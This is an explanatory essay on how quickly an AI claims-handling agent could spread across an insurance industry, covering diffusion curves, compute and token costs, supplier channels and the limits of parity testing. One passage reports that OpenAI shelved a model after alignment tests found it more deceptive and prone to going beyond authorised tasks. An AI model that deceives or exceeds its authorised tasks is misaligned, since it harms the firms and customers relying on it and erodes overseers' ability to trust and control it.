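# How quickly one capable AI agent could spread across an industry

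## How the spread of a technology is measured

The diffusion of a technology is the spread of its use among the firms or people who could use it. Economists have measured it since the 1950s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, traced how farmers in different parts of the United States adopted hybrid seed, and Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, tracked the spread of twelve innovations in four industries. Both fitted their data with the same S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the end.

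An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps by itself. A task is one kind of work, and a job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. If a laboratory builds an agent that matches people on one task, the time until most of an industry uses it for that task depends partly on the technology and the firms, and partly on which events mark the start and end of the measurement.

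### The claims example

The arithmetic uses an invented industry, called the claims example, in which 1,000 firms handle insurance claims and employ 100,000 clerks in total. Each clerk spends 1,000 hours a year on one task, checking routine claims against the policy and deciding what to pay, and the rest of the working year on other tasks. A clerk's time costs $30 an hour and each routine claim takes 20 minutes, so each one costs $10.

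One clerk handles 3,000 cases a year at a cost of $30,000. The average firm, with 100 clerks, handles 300,000 cases a year for $3 million, and the whole industry handles 300 million for $3 billion. These figures are hypothetical, and they are round so that readers can check the arithmetic.

### Four dates

People who disagree about how fast a technology spreads are often counting from different events. For an agent, four dates matter:

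- Ability: the agent equals people on the task in a test.
- Release: a firm can buy the agent as a working product.
- First use: some firm in the industry puts it to regular use.
- Majority use: the agent does more than half of the task across the industry. In the claims example, that means more than 150 million cases a year.

Years can pass between a technology's invention, its first substantial sales and its adoption by users, as happened with hybrid corn. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, dates the modern method of breeding it to 1918 at the latest, but seed companies began selling it on a substantial scale only in the early 1930s. By 1936 farmers in parts of Iowa were planting a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids. Farmers in parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948.

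Griliches warns against concluding that southern farmers were slow to accept hybrids. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good ones for the South only began to appear in the mid-1940s. The delay in Alabama was thirty years if counted from 1918, but a few years if counted from when a farmer there could buy suitable seed.

### How many firms, and how much of the task

Adoption means that a firm uses the agent regularly. The depth of adoption is the share of the task that the agent does in that firm. A firm that sends one claim in twenty to an agent and a firm that sends nearly all of them have both adopted it, but the effect on their clerks is very different.

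If firms are of equal size, the agent's share of the industry's task equals the share of firms that have adopted it multiplied by the average depth among those firms. If 600 of the 1,000 claims firms have adopted the agent and it handles half the cases in each, adoption is 60 percent by number of firms, but the agent handles 30 percent of the cases, or 90 million. Clerks handle the other 210 million.

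A technology can take as long to spread within firms as it does to spread between them. Griliches notes that almost no Iowa farmer planted all of his corn land with hybrid seed on the first try, and that first-time users became bolder only late in the process. American railroads were even slower to switch fully to diesel locomotives. In *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, Metcalfe cites Mansfield's later study of 30 randomly chosen railroads, which found that more than 70 percent took over eight years to complete the switch and a tenth took more than 14.

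The same split appears in present-day AI use. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) examined account records for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to organisations. The amount of text it generated grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already adopted it by June 2025, the amount grew nearly fourfold, so about half of the total increase came from deeper use by existing customers, which a count of customers would have missed. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, and the volume of text is a loose proxy for work done, since longer answers also raise it. Almost all of the text came from chats with people, and little came from agents.

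### The logistic curve and the 10–90 time

The S-shaped curve that Griliches and Mansfield used is the logistic curve. Let *a* be adoption as a fraction of its final level, so that *a* runs from 0 to 1. Its rate of change is

da/dt = κa(1 − a)

where κ (the Greek letter kappa) sets the pace and has the unit "per year". The product a(1 − a) is small when *a* is near 0 or near 1, and largest at one half, where adoption rises at κ/4 a year.

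To find how long adoption takes to get from one level to another, put everything involving *a* on one side:

da / [a(1 − a)] = κ dt

Integrating both sides gives

ln[a/(1 − a)] = κt + constant

The quantity a/(1 − a) is the odds, the ratio of adoption so far to adoption still to come, and its logarithm rises in a straight line. At 10 percent the odds are 1/9. At 90 percent they are 9, which is 81 times as much. The time between those two points, the 10–90 time, is therefore

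T = ln 81 / κ ≈ 4.39 / κ

The 10–90 time is 14.6 years when κ = 0.30 a year and 4.4 years when κ = 1.0. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, uses these two paths to compare how displaced workers fare in a slow and a fast transition. For an industry to change over within months, κ has to be far higher than either value, as the table shows. The table's last column applies the curve to the claims example, starting with one adopter among 1,000 firms and assuming that all of them eventually adopt.

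| κ per year | 10–90 time | Fastest rise, in percentage points a month | From the first firm to the 500th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 14.6 years | 0.6 | 23 years |
| 1.0 | 4.4 years | 2.1 | 6.9 years |
| 4.4 | 1 year | 9 | 19 months |
| 8.8 | 6 months | 18 | 9 months |

The 10–90 time leaves out the slow start, which can take longer than the 10–90 period itself. At κ = 1.0, the claims industry takes 4.7 years to go from its first adopter to its hundredth, and another 4.4 years to reach its nine-hundredth. The first figure is rough because a smooth equation understates the role of chance when there are few adopters. After four years, fewer than a tenth of firms would be using the agent, and an observer might well think it had failed.

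The final level can also be low. By 1959 farmers were planting hybrids on close to 100 percent of the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, the share had settled at roughly 30 to 60 percent because hybrids were not profitable on the poorer land. If the final level is 40 percent, the 10–90 time measures the rise from 4 to 36 percent of the acreage.

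Depth adds a further delay. If the average depth among adopting firms rises along the same curve as the share of firms that have adopted, *a*, then the agent's share of the task is *a* squared, which reaches one half only when 71 percent of firms have adopted. That happens 0.88/κ years after half the firms have adopted, which is 2.9 years at κ = 0.30 and almost 11 months at κ = 1.0.

### Why the curve has this shape

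The usual explanation is imitation. Firms that have not adopted the technology watch whether adopters profit, and they face more competitive pressure as more rivals switch. In the equation, each holdout's chance of switching in a short period is proportional to *a*, the share of firms that have already switched. Adoption is therefore slow early on, when there are few firms to copy, and near the end, when few firms are left to switch. In Mansfield's model, the fraction of holdouts that switch in a given period depends on how many firms already use the innovation, how profitable it is and how much it costs to install.

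An S-shaped adoption curve can also arise without imitation if firms face different switching costs. As the price falls, a few firms adopt first, then the majority, and finally the stragglers. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, sort the theories into these two families, one based on imitation and the other on differences between firms. An S-shaped curve is consistent with either, so it cannot show which mechanism is at work.

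κ can also change over time. Metcalfe points out that suppliers improve an innovation and change its price while it spreads, which alters both the pace and the ceiling of adoption. This applies especially to an agent whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months. Metcalfe also notes that many real curves are asymmetrical, rising early and then tailing off slowly. A logistic curve with a fixed κ is useful for describing how fast a technology spreads, but it is a poor way to forecast that speed from a few early data points.

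### What made some technologies spread faster

Griliches found that profit explained much of the difference between regions. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than the older varieties almost everywhere, so they added more corn where harvests were already large. Farmers switched faster where yields were high and farms had many acres in corn. Griliches argues that farmers respond faster to a larger reward and, in an uncertain trade, notice a large difference sooner.

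The regional evidence does not fully separate the effect of profit from that of farmers' circumstances, because poor corn land and poor farmers tended to go together. Sociologists of the time put more weight on education, personality and social standing, and Griliches accepted that such traits might decide which farmer in a district adopted first. The best evidence that profit mattered comes from the western edge of the Corn Belt, where the land was poor but the farmers were not especially poor, and adoption was still slow.

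Mansfield studied twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and the railroads, including diesel locomotives and continuous mining machines. Metcalfe reports that it took five to ten years on average for half the firms in an industry to begin using an important innovation. Innovations spread faster when they were more profitable and slower when they required a larger initial investment, and these two factors accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in speed. That fit is less impressive than it sounds because there were only twelve innovations, but the result agrees with the corn study, which used different data on a very different technology.

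In the claims example, a firm's decision to adopt should therefore depend on its size as well as the saving per case. A firm with 10 clerks spends $300,000 a year on the task and a firm with 1,000 clerks spends $30 million, so the same percentage saving saves the larger firm a hundred times as much money.

### Long-run averages, and how far they apply to software

Studies of whole countries report much longer delays. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. This lag starts at invention, which may come long before there is a product to buy, and ends when a country adopts the technology, so it doesn't measure how long the technology then takes to spread through an industry. The average also combines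 rich countries with poor ones, and technologies as different as steamships and the internet.

Adoption lags have shortened a great deal. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) calculated that for every ten years later a technology was invented, countries adopted it 4.3 years faster, and that this trend began long before computers. Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, ranging from 117 years for mechanical spindles to 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. (The 4G figure counts people living within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it.) Recent inventions don't always spread quickly, though, and the same estimates give lags of 37 years for electric cars and 56 for solar power. The dataset also consists of major technologies that spread widely, so it provides little evidence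 about those that never caught on.

There are good reasons to expect software to spread faster than these averages. Most of the firms Mansfield studied had to buy new plant or machinery, and several of the technologies in the country data needed railways, power lines or steelworks. A firm can use an agent through the computers and connections it already has. Hybrid corn is a closer precedent in this respect, because farmers needed only different seed, but they still spent years trying it on part of their land before planting it on the rest.

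A corn farmer had only one harvest a year to learn from, while the average claims firm handles almost 6,000 cases a week. The firm could run an agent beside its clerks and learn within days how often their decisions agree. Some of the costliest mistakes would take longer to find, because the firm may discover that a claim was wrongly refused only when the customer disputes it months later.

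## From one trained agent to many working copies

For the claims industry to switch to an agent within months, suppliers have to provide it to hundreds of firms at about the same time. Production held back many earlier technologies at this stage. Seed companies had to grow hybrid corn in fields, and manufacturers had to build each diesel locomotive. An agent's developer, by contrast, trains a model once and can then run as many copies as the available computers allow.

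### Training once, copying many times

The core of an agent is its model, a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer arrives at those numbers through training, which can take months and cost a great deal, but has to happen only once for each model. To run the agent, an operator loads the weights onto chips in a data centre and sends it work. A copy is one running instance, and the same chips can run many copies together. By the reckoning in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a single rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips could serve hundreds of users at once. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI.)

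Suppose a developer spends $300 million training an agent to handle insurance claims. If only one average insurer used it, the training would cost $1,000 per case in the first year. If the whole industry used it, the training would cost $1 per case, because it would be spread over 300 million cases. The developer therefore has a strong reason to sell to every insurer, and can afford to spend far more on training one agent than any insurer could on training one clerk.

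Firms have to train each person separately. If a new clerk needs 500 paid hours of instruction before working alone, training each one costs $15,000, no matter how many the firm has already trained. If a fifth of the industry's 100,000 clerks leave every year, firms spend $300 million a year training replacements, as much as the developer spent once on the agent.

Hiring also takes time. Suppose a hailstorm triples an average firm's routine claims for a month, from 25,000 to 75,000. The firm would need about 100 more full-time staff to handle the extra cases, but the surge would be over by the time it had hired and trained them. A firm that uses an agent would send its supplier three times as many cases, pay three times as much for that month, and have no extra staff to lay off afterward.

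Most customers never receive a copy of the model's weights. Their software sends text over the internet to the supplier's data centre and gets text back through an application programming interface (API), a connection meant for programs rather than people. The supplier bills by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Some developers, such as the Chinese company Moonshot with its Kimi models, instead publish their weights, so anyone with suitable chips can run the model.

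When the model runs in the supplier's data centre, an improvement can reach every customer on the same day. Google launched a model called Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, and by December 4 customers had put 100 trillion tokens through it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Gemini 4 Neon Passes 100 Trillion Tokens in Two Weeks*, reported that no earlier Gemini model had reached that total so quickly. Many of those customers had probably connected their software to Google long before and could switch by changing the model name in a setting. An industry may take years to adopt its first agent, but a replacement can take over most of its work in weeks.

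The supplier can withdraw a model just as fast. On October 9, 2026, Google removed two of the three Gemini models that people with free accounts had been using (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). A new version can also be better on average but worse on some kinds of cases, so a careful insurer would test it before letting it pay claims. Suppliers commonly keep older versions running for a while so that customers have time to test.

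### Patel's list of advantages

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people underrate what copying makes possible. In his essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, he imagines companies that copy their best engineer a thousand times, or copy a whole team whose members work well together. Each copy would pass what it learns to a central model, which would share it with all the others. Only computing power would limit the number of workers. Patel was writing about future systems that can do nearly anything a person can, and he gave this scenario only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right.

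A later essay, Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), applies the idea to hiring. Employers can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive. A new copy of an agent the firm has already vetted carries no such risk. It could also read all the firm's messages and documents within minutes and immediately pick up the skills other copies had learned there. Patel concludes that firms would take on human-level AI workers more easily than they hire people, and thinks adoption has been slow because the models still lack abilities they need.

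Products on sale in 2026 deliver some of this. Copying works as Patel describes. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions and files have the same skills, and a firm can start the second in seconds.

Neon can take in a million tokens at once, roughly 750,000 words, which is enough for an insurer's policy wordings and procedure manuals but not for its archive of past cases. If each case fills 10,000 tokens, one year of an average firm's files comes to 3 billion tokens, or 3,000 times Neon's limit. Reading them all would cost only about $9,000 at Neon's price of $3 per million input tokens, but the agent couldn't consider them all at once when deciding a claim. It has to search the archive for relevant files, and it can miss some. Each new session also starts with no memory of the last one unless the surrounding software has saved notes.

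Vetting an agent once can partly replace vetting each copy. To learn the error rates of 100 clerks, a firm would have to check a sample of each clerk's work. With 100 copies of an agent, it can estimate the error rate to the same precision from one sample, and other insurers can learn something from the result too. But the result holds only for the same version of the model, the same instructions and a similar mix of claims. Using identical copies reduces the vetting needed, but it also means that an undetected fault is present in every copy.

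Shared learning is the advantage that AI products deliver least. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so a copy that has handled 9,999 claims has learned nothing lasting from them. Patel wrote in December 2025 that AI systems still had no robust and efficient way to learn company-specific skills, and expected them to take another five to ten years to match people at this, with partial versions arriving sooner. A firm can get some of the benefit by manually adding clerks' corrections to the agent's written instructions, which every copy in the firm then follows from the next case on. People can't spread a lesson through an office that quickly. Lessons spread between firms mainly through the developer's next round of training, but many developers promise business customers not to train on their data.

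### Routes to the customer

A supplier that can start a million copies still needs firms to give those copies access to their claims. In the claims example, the supplier needs at least 500 firms of average size as customers to reach majority use, and more if the agent does only part of the task at each.

The developer can sell to each firm directly, which works well for the biggest buyers. Google reported on its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that nearly 90 percent of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, were using Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for organisations. That figure doesn't measure how much each company uses the product. A sales force can visit a hundred giant companies, but reaching a thousand insurers, many of them small, takes many more meetings and brings in much less revenue from each.

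For customers whose systems are hard to connect, the developer can send "forward-deployed engineers" to work inside the firm. The data-analysis company Palantir made the practice well known, and OpenAI and Anthropic both use it. These engineers can work with the firm's real systems and habits, but the agent's spread then depends again on the supply of trained people, a limit that copying had removed. If a team of five needs three months at each insurer, connecting 500 insurers takes 625 engineer-years. A developer with 100 such engineers would need more than six years. To finish in one year, it would need 625 trained engineers working on nothing but insurance. Teams would get faster as they met the same claims systems again, and agents could write much of the connecting software, so these figures are more a starting point than a forecast.

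An agent can spread faster through outsourcing contractors. Many insurers already pay outside companies, called third-party administrators, to handle claims. If one contractor does this work for 50 insurers, the agent reaches all 50 when that contractor adopts it, and the insurers go on sending claims as before. The contractor's incentive to adopt the agent depends heavily on how the insurers pay. A contractor that charges a fixed fee per claim keeps whatever the agent saves, but one that bills by the hour loses revenue with every hour of work the agent takes over, so it has reason to delay until a rival forces a lower price.

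An agent can spread most widely through software that an industry already uses. Epic, for example, sells the health-record system that doctors and nurses use every day at many large American hospitals, and Guidewire sells claims systems to insurers. Such a vendor has already done much of what a new supplier would have to do at each firm. A claims system, for instance, already holds the claim files, controls which employees may approve which payments, and records each decision. The vendor also has a signed contract and has passed the customer's security checks. It can add an agent as a button on a screen that clerks already use, and if it hosts the program itself, it can do this for every customer in one update.

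Suppose one vendor supplies 600 of the 1,000 claims firms. A single update releases the agent to all 600 on the same day. This doesn't guarantee majority use, because the agent would have to handle more than 83 percent of the cases at those firms to reach half of the industry's total. Some firms would leave the feature switched off, and others would run an old version of the program on their own machines and not receive the update. The vendor can also slow adoption by choosing a weaker agent, charging a high price or refusing to let competing agents connect.

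Consumer companies can reach many people with a new feature by adding it to a product they already use. Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than a billion in the year to October 2026, and Rijo reported that Google would next add agents to its search engine, which people already use without signing up for anything new. Google can do this without anyone's permission, but a claims vendor needs its customers' managers and lawyers to agree first to let software decide what to pay.

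### How much computing the work needs

The physical limit on copies is inference compute, the computing capacity that runs trained models, as distinct from the capacity that trains them. Whether there is enough for an industry comes down to one division:

time needed = cases × tokens per case ÷ tokens served per second

The number of tokens per case is easy to underestimate. An agent works in steps, such as opening the claim, looking up the policy and deciding what to do next. Each step is a new request in which the model processes the accumulated text again, so a decision that ends in a one-page letter may involve hundreds of pages of input. Epoch AI assumes that a typical agent request has 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, based mainly on coding agents. Eight such requests use about 200,000 tokens, the figure assumed here for a routine claim.

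The claims industry then needs 300 million × 200,000 = 60 trillion tokens a year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the supplier must serve 1.9 million tokens a second on average.

Big technology companies already use this much internally. The whole claims industry would need as many tokens in a year as Meta's 85,000 employees used in a single month, which was 60 trillion according to Epoch AI. Suppliers serve even more to their customers. Rijo put the traffic through Google's model APIs at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier. At that rate, Google would process the claims industry's yearly total in about 31 hours. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the research publication Exponential View that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second.

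| | Tokens per second | Multiple of the claims average |
|---|---|---|
| Claims example, spread evenly over the year | 1.9 million | 1 |
| Claims example, office hours only | 8.3 million | 4.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, average over its first 16 days | 72 million | 38 |
| Google's model APIs, third quarter of 2026 | 530 million | 280 |
| All providers, estimate cited in May 2026 | 5 billion | 2,600 |

To allow for peaks, the second row assumes that firms send claims only during 2,000 office hours a year, so the supplier needs 4.4 times the average capacity. A large storm would push the peak higher. Google's API traffic grew by about 10 billion tokens a minute between the second and third quarters of 2026, which is 20 times the office-hours figure. Routine claims can wait a few hours, so firms can send many of them overnight, when fewer customers are using the service.

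The industry would also need few copies. At 35 output tokens a second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI expects users to accept, an agent needs about four minutes to write the roughly 7,700 tokens each case requires. About 2,100 copies running day and night could do all the writing for the industry. The actual number would be higher, because copies also spend time reading and waiting for the firms' software to respond, but it would still be very small compared with 100,000 clerks.

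Epoch AI's model of the hardware supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of the newest generation of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, about 48,000 racks, could produce 6 billion output tokens a second on requests of the length assumed here, or 125,000 per rack. The whole claims industry needs about 73,000 on average, so on paper one rack could carry the load. This figure is optimistic because it assumes a model the size of Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI thinks that leading closed models such as GPT-5.5 are significantly larger. Its calibration tests also ran on systems smaller than a full rack. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, 100 racks would be enough for the industry's average load.

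Longer files would require more computing capacity. When Epoch AI increased the input sixteenfold, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, the estimated output of the same chips fell fortyfold, from 20 billion tokens a second to 500 million. A claim with a long medical history could therefore use far more capacity than a simple one. Having a second agent check every decision would also increase the capacity needed.

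### Token prices

Google charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Neon, according to Faisal. Under the assumptions above, a claim uses about 192,000 input tokens (58 cents) and 7,700 output tokens (12 cents). The total is about 70 cents a claim, compared with $10 for a clerk's time. For the whole industry, the tokens would cost about $210 million a year.

Much of the input repeats from one step to the next. Suppliers charge less for text they have recently processed because they can keep the intermediate results in a cache. When Epoch AI priced coding work, it assumed that 80 percent of the input would qualify for the lower rate. Caching reduces computation but takes up memory. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that measures how fast chips run AI models, notes that long conversations strain the chips' fast memory and force operators to move part of the cache to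 slower storage.

Prices differ widely between models. In May 2026, Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. An insurer would save a lot if the cheaper model were good enough for routine claims.

Prices for a fixed level of ability also fall quickly. Thompson (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, compiled past prices for running standard tests and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year. At that pace, 70 cents becomes 7 to 14 cents within a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an Epoch AI study which found that no earlier transformative technology had become cheaper so fast. However, Thompson also found that much of the progress on hard tests came from models that cost more to run. A firm therefore benefits from falling prices if an agent that matches its clerks today is good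 enough, but it may save nothing if it always wants the newest model.

### Whether capacity will keep up with demand

Processing one industry's claims would use very little of the world's chip capacity, but other industries would run agents too. A thousand industries of the same size would need 1.9 billion tokens a second, more than three times what Google's APIs served in the third quarter of 2026.

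Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 could do 4.6 times as much agent work as all those sold by mid-2025. At that rate, capacity doubled about every five and a half months. The chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold over the same year.

Newer chips account for most of the gap, and the way a model handles a request helps explain it. The model first reads the input, processing all the tokens together, and its speed depends on how fast the chips do arithmetic. It then writes the output one token at a time. For each token, the chips must fetch the model's weights and the cached text from memory, so the speed depends on how quickly data can move, known as memory bandwidth. Epoch AI found that the world's total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and its arithmetic capacity 3.4-fold. It expects the 4.6-fold pace to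 slow. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents chip production could support. They started from forecasts of high-bandwidth memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, because AI chips need this fast memory and its supply limits how many can be made. They concluded that two years of chip output could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Some of those chips could sit idle if data centres are built too slowly.

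These estimates are very rough. Epoch AI earlier estimated how many digital workers a company like OpenAI could run, with a central estimate of 7 million and a plausible range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Even the bottom of that range is far above the few thousand copies needed in the claims example. World totals also overstate what any one supplier can offer, since Epoch AI finds that most AI computing capacity probably doesn't go to the leading developers.

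Demand may be growing faster than supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the growth in token use at roughly tenfold a year and the growth in capacity at 3.4-fold, so the ratio of capacity to demand falls by a factor of about 2.9 each year. It estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, mostly by assuming that software engineers everywhere used AI as heavily as those at Meta and Apple. Capacity, at 6 billion, is 30 times the low estimate, and at those growth rates demand would catch up in a little over three years. Capacity is only 1.5 times the high estimate, in which case demand would catch up in under five months. For the longest requests, capacity was already below the high estimate. Tenfold annual growth can't go on for long, and Epoch AI calls its demand figures highly uncertain, but they make a shortage of capacity for agents plausible just when many industries want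 to start using them.

A shortage would raise prices before it cut off the claims industry's access to the models. If token prices rose tenfold, the tokens for each case would cost about $7, still less than a clerk's time. Insurers could therefore outbid people who use the same models for less valuable tasks, but they would save less and so have less reason to adopt the agent quickly.

### Delays that suppliers choose

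Suppliers sometimes ration scarce capacity by means other than price. In the same analysis, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic had cut customers' quotas at peak hours and given them incentives to work at other times. An insurer with a backlog of routine claims can adapt by running them at night, but a firm that had promised customers an answer while they waited on the phone would find this harder.

A developer may also hold back a model because some users could misuse it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Rijo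 reported that in October Google similarly gave Gemini 4 Carbon first to a group of trusted cyber defenders.

Neither restriction concerned insurance, but one general model does many kinds of work, so a danger in one kind can delay all the others. An insurer waiting for a model as capable as Mythos would have waited about two months because of a risk that its own use did not pose. Safeguards that act on particular requests shorten such delays, since the developer can block hacking and still sell the model for claims handling.

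A model can also fail its developer's own tests. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. Going beyond authorised tasks would be a serious fault in an agent that can pay claims. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned. The company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

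A two-month delay matters more if the industry would otherwise adopt the agent quickly. It is a third of a six-month 10–90 time, but only about 4 percent of a 4.4-year one. An insurer also doesn't need to wait for the newest model if an older one already handles routine claims well enough.

Competition limits how long one company's caution can delay an industry. Patel observes that the three leading developers overtake one another every month or so, with others close behind. If one of them withholds a model, customers can often buy a similar one from a rival soon. If every leading developer held back, customers could still turn to models with published weights, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best model with published weights was six to seven months behind the best closed models on tests of hacking skill. If the gap is about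 the same for claims work, holding back would delay the industry by little more than half a year.

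## What matching a person on one task leaves unproved

Suppliers could run enough copies to handle every routine claim in the industry, but insurers will use them only if the copies do the work well. A laboratory usually tries to show that they do by testing its agent against people on a sample of the task. A good result marks the date of ability, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent will perform on a particular insurer's claims month after month.

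### How a parity test is built

A laboratory might give the agent and an experienced clerk the file and policy for each of 500 past claims. Other claims specialists would then grade both decisions without knowing who had made them. If they accept the agent's decisions as often as the clerk's, the agent has matched the clerk on that sample.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, ran a much broader test of written work, though without human answers for comparison. From the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks, they used an AI model to pick out the 63 percent of tasks where a language model might save at least a tenth of a worker's time. Another model wrote short, realistic examples of each task. The researchers gave these to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 and asked for answers of at most 700 words. People with at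 least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers without being told that AI had written them. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 grades.

Grades ran from 1 to 9 and reflected how a manager would probably see the answer. A 7 meant the answer only just met the requirements, but a firm could use it without edits. An 8 matched the work of an average employee, and a 9 was better. Across all models and tasks, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, 50 percent scored at least 8 and 27 percent scored 9. The 60 percent figure overstates how often the models matched people, because it includes answers that scored 7, which is below the level of an average employee.

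On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate at the minimum standard rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If that trend continues, Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 success rates on most of the study's tasks will reach 88 to 97 percent at the minimum standard, depending on task length, and 85 to 96 percent at the standard of an average worker. They treat the projection as an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in training methods may slow. But the newest model in the study dates from August 2025, and every model answered from a single prompt without tools, so the results may understate what an agent can do in late 2026.

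Even at the projected rates, many of an average claims firm's decisions would fall below the minimum standard: 9,000 a year at 97 percent and 36,000 at 88 percent.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

The study's title contrasts two ways in which AI could improve. In a crashing wave, models go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding, within a short time, and then do the same for longer tasks. In a rising tide, they improve gradually on short and long tasks together. The difference depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For all models together, Mertens and colleagues fitted the curve

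ln[p/(1 − p)] = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ T

where p is the chance of an acceptable answer and T is the time a person would need, in minutes. This gives a success rate of 63 percent on one-hour tasks and 57 percent on ten-hour tasks, a very gentle decline. Newer models raised the whole curve by about the same amount at every length, which is the pattern of a rising tide.

Earlier work by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found a slope about four times as steep on software and research problems. With that slope, making a task ten times longer would cut success from 60 percent to about 34 percent. Mertens and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the gap, METR's very short tasks and errors in the reported task times, and concluded that neither was likely. They think the kind of work matters more, since METR's problems mostly had definite right answers.

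If agents improve gradually, insurers would have several years to watch and prepare, but adoption could still be sudden. If most insurers refuse to use an agent until it gets 99 percent of claims right, those insurers will become willing at about the same time, however slowly the agent reached that accuracy.

### What the sample leaves out

Rare cases barely affect a test result. Suppose one claim in 200 involves two overlapping policies, and the agent gets all of these wrong. A test of 500 claims would contain two or three of them, which would lower the agent's score by about half a percentage point, but the industry would receive 1.5 million such claims a year.

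Even a perfect score doesn't prove that an agent makes no errors. If an agent's true error rate is e, its chance of getting n random claims right in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/e. An agent that makes no mistakes on 300 claims could therefore have an error rate of up to about 1 percent. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 claims without a mistake. Few laboratories could collect and grade that many, but the average insurer receives that many in a little over five weeks.

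Most tests also count every mistake equally. Suppose a clerk gets 2 percent of claims wrong at an average cost of $100, or $2 per claim. The agent gets only 1 percent wrong, but one claim in 1,000 has a mistake that costs $20,000, while its other mistakes cost $100 each. Its mistakes then cost about $21 per claim. The agent makes half as many mistakes as the clerk, but they cost the insurer about $19 more per claim, which is about twice what it saves by replacing $10 of the clerk's time with 70 cents' worth of tokens.

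Context is harder to include in a test. Mertens and colleagues required every example to contain all the information needed to answer it, so their test didn't measure whether a model can notice that something is missing and look for it. A good claims clerk does this when, for example, the repair estimate is in another system or the customer mentioned an earlier leak only on the phone. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that supplying such information to a model in a real firm may be difficult or expensive, or that regulations may restrict it.

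A test with fixed instructions doesn't measure whether an agent can handle changes to them. An insurer might tell its clerks on a Tuesday to stop paying one builder's invoices, then on Thursday exempt repairs that had already begun. The agent would have to apply both changes to the right claims. A test taken on one day also doesn't measure learning. A new clerk who only matches the agent in January may be much better by June, after corrections from colleagues.

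### Average success and reliability

Two agents with the same average success rate can fail in very different ways. One might decide 90 percent of insurance claims correctly and always fail on the remaining 10 percent, which involve handwritten invoices. The insurer can send those claims to clerks and trust the agent with the rest. Another agent might also get 90 percent right but fail at random. It might decide the same claim correctly once and wrongly the next time, so the insurer can't tell in advance which claims to send to clerks.

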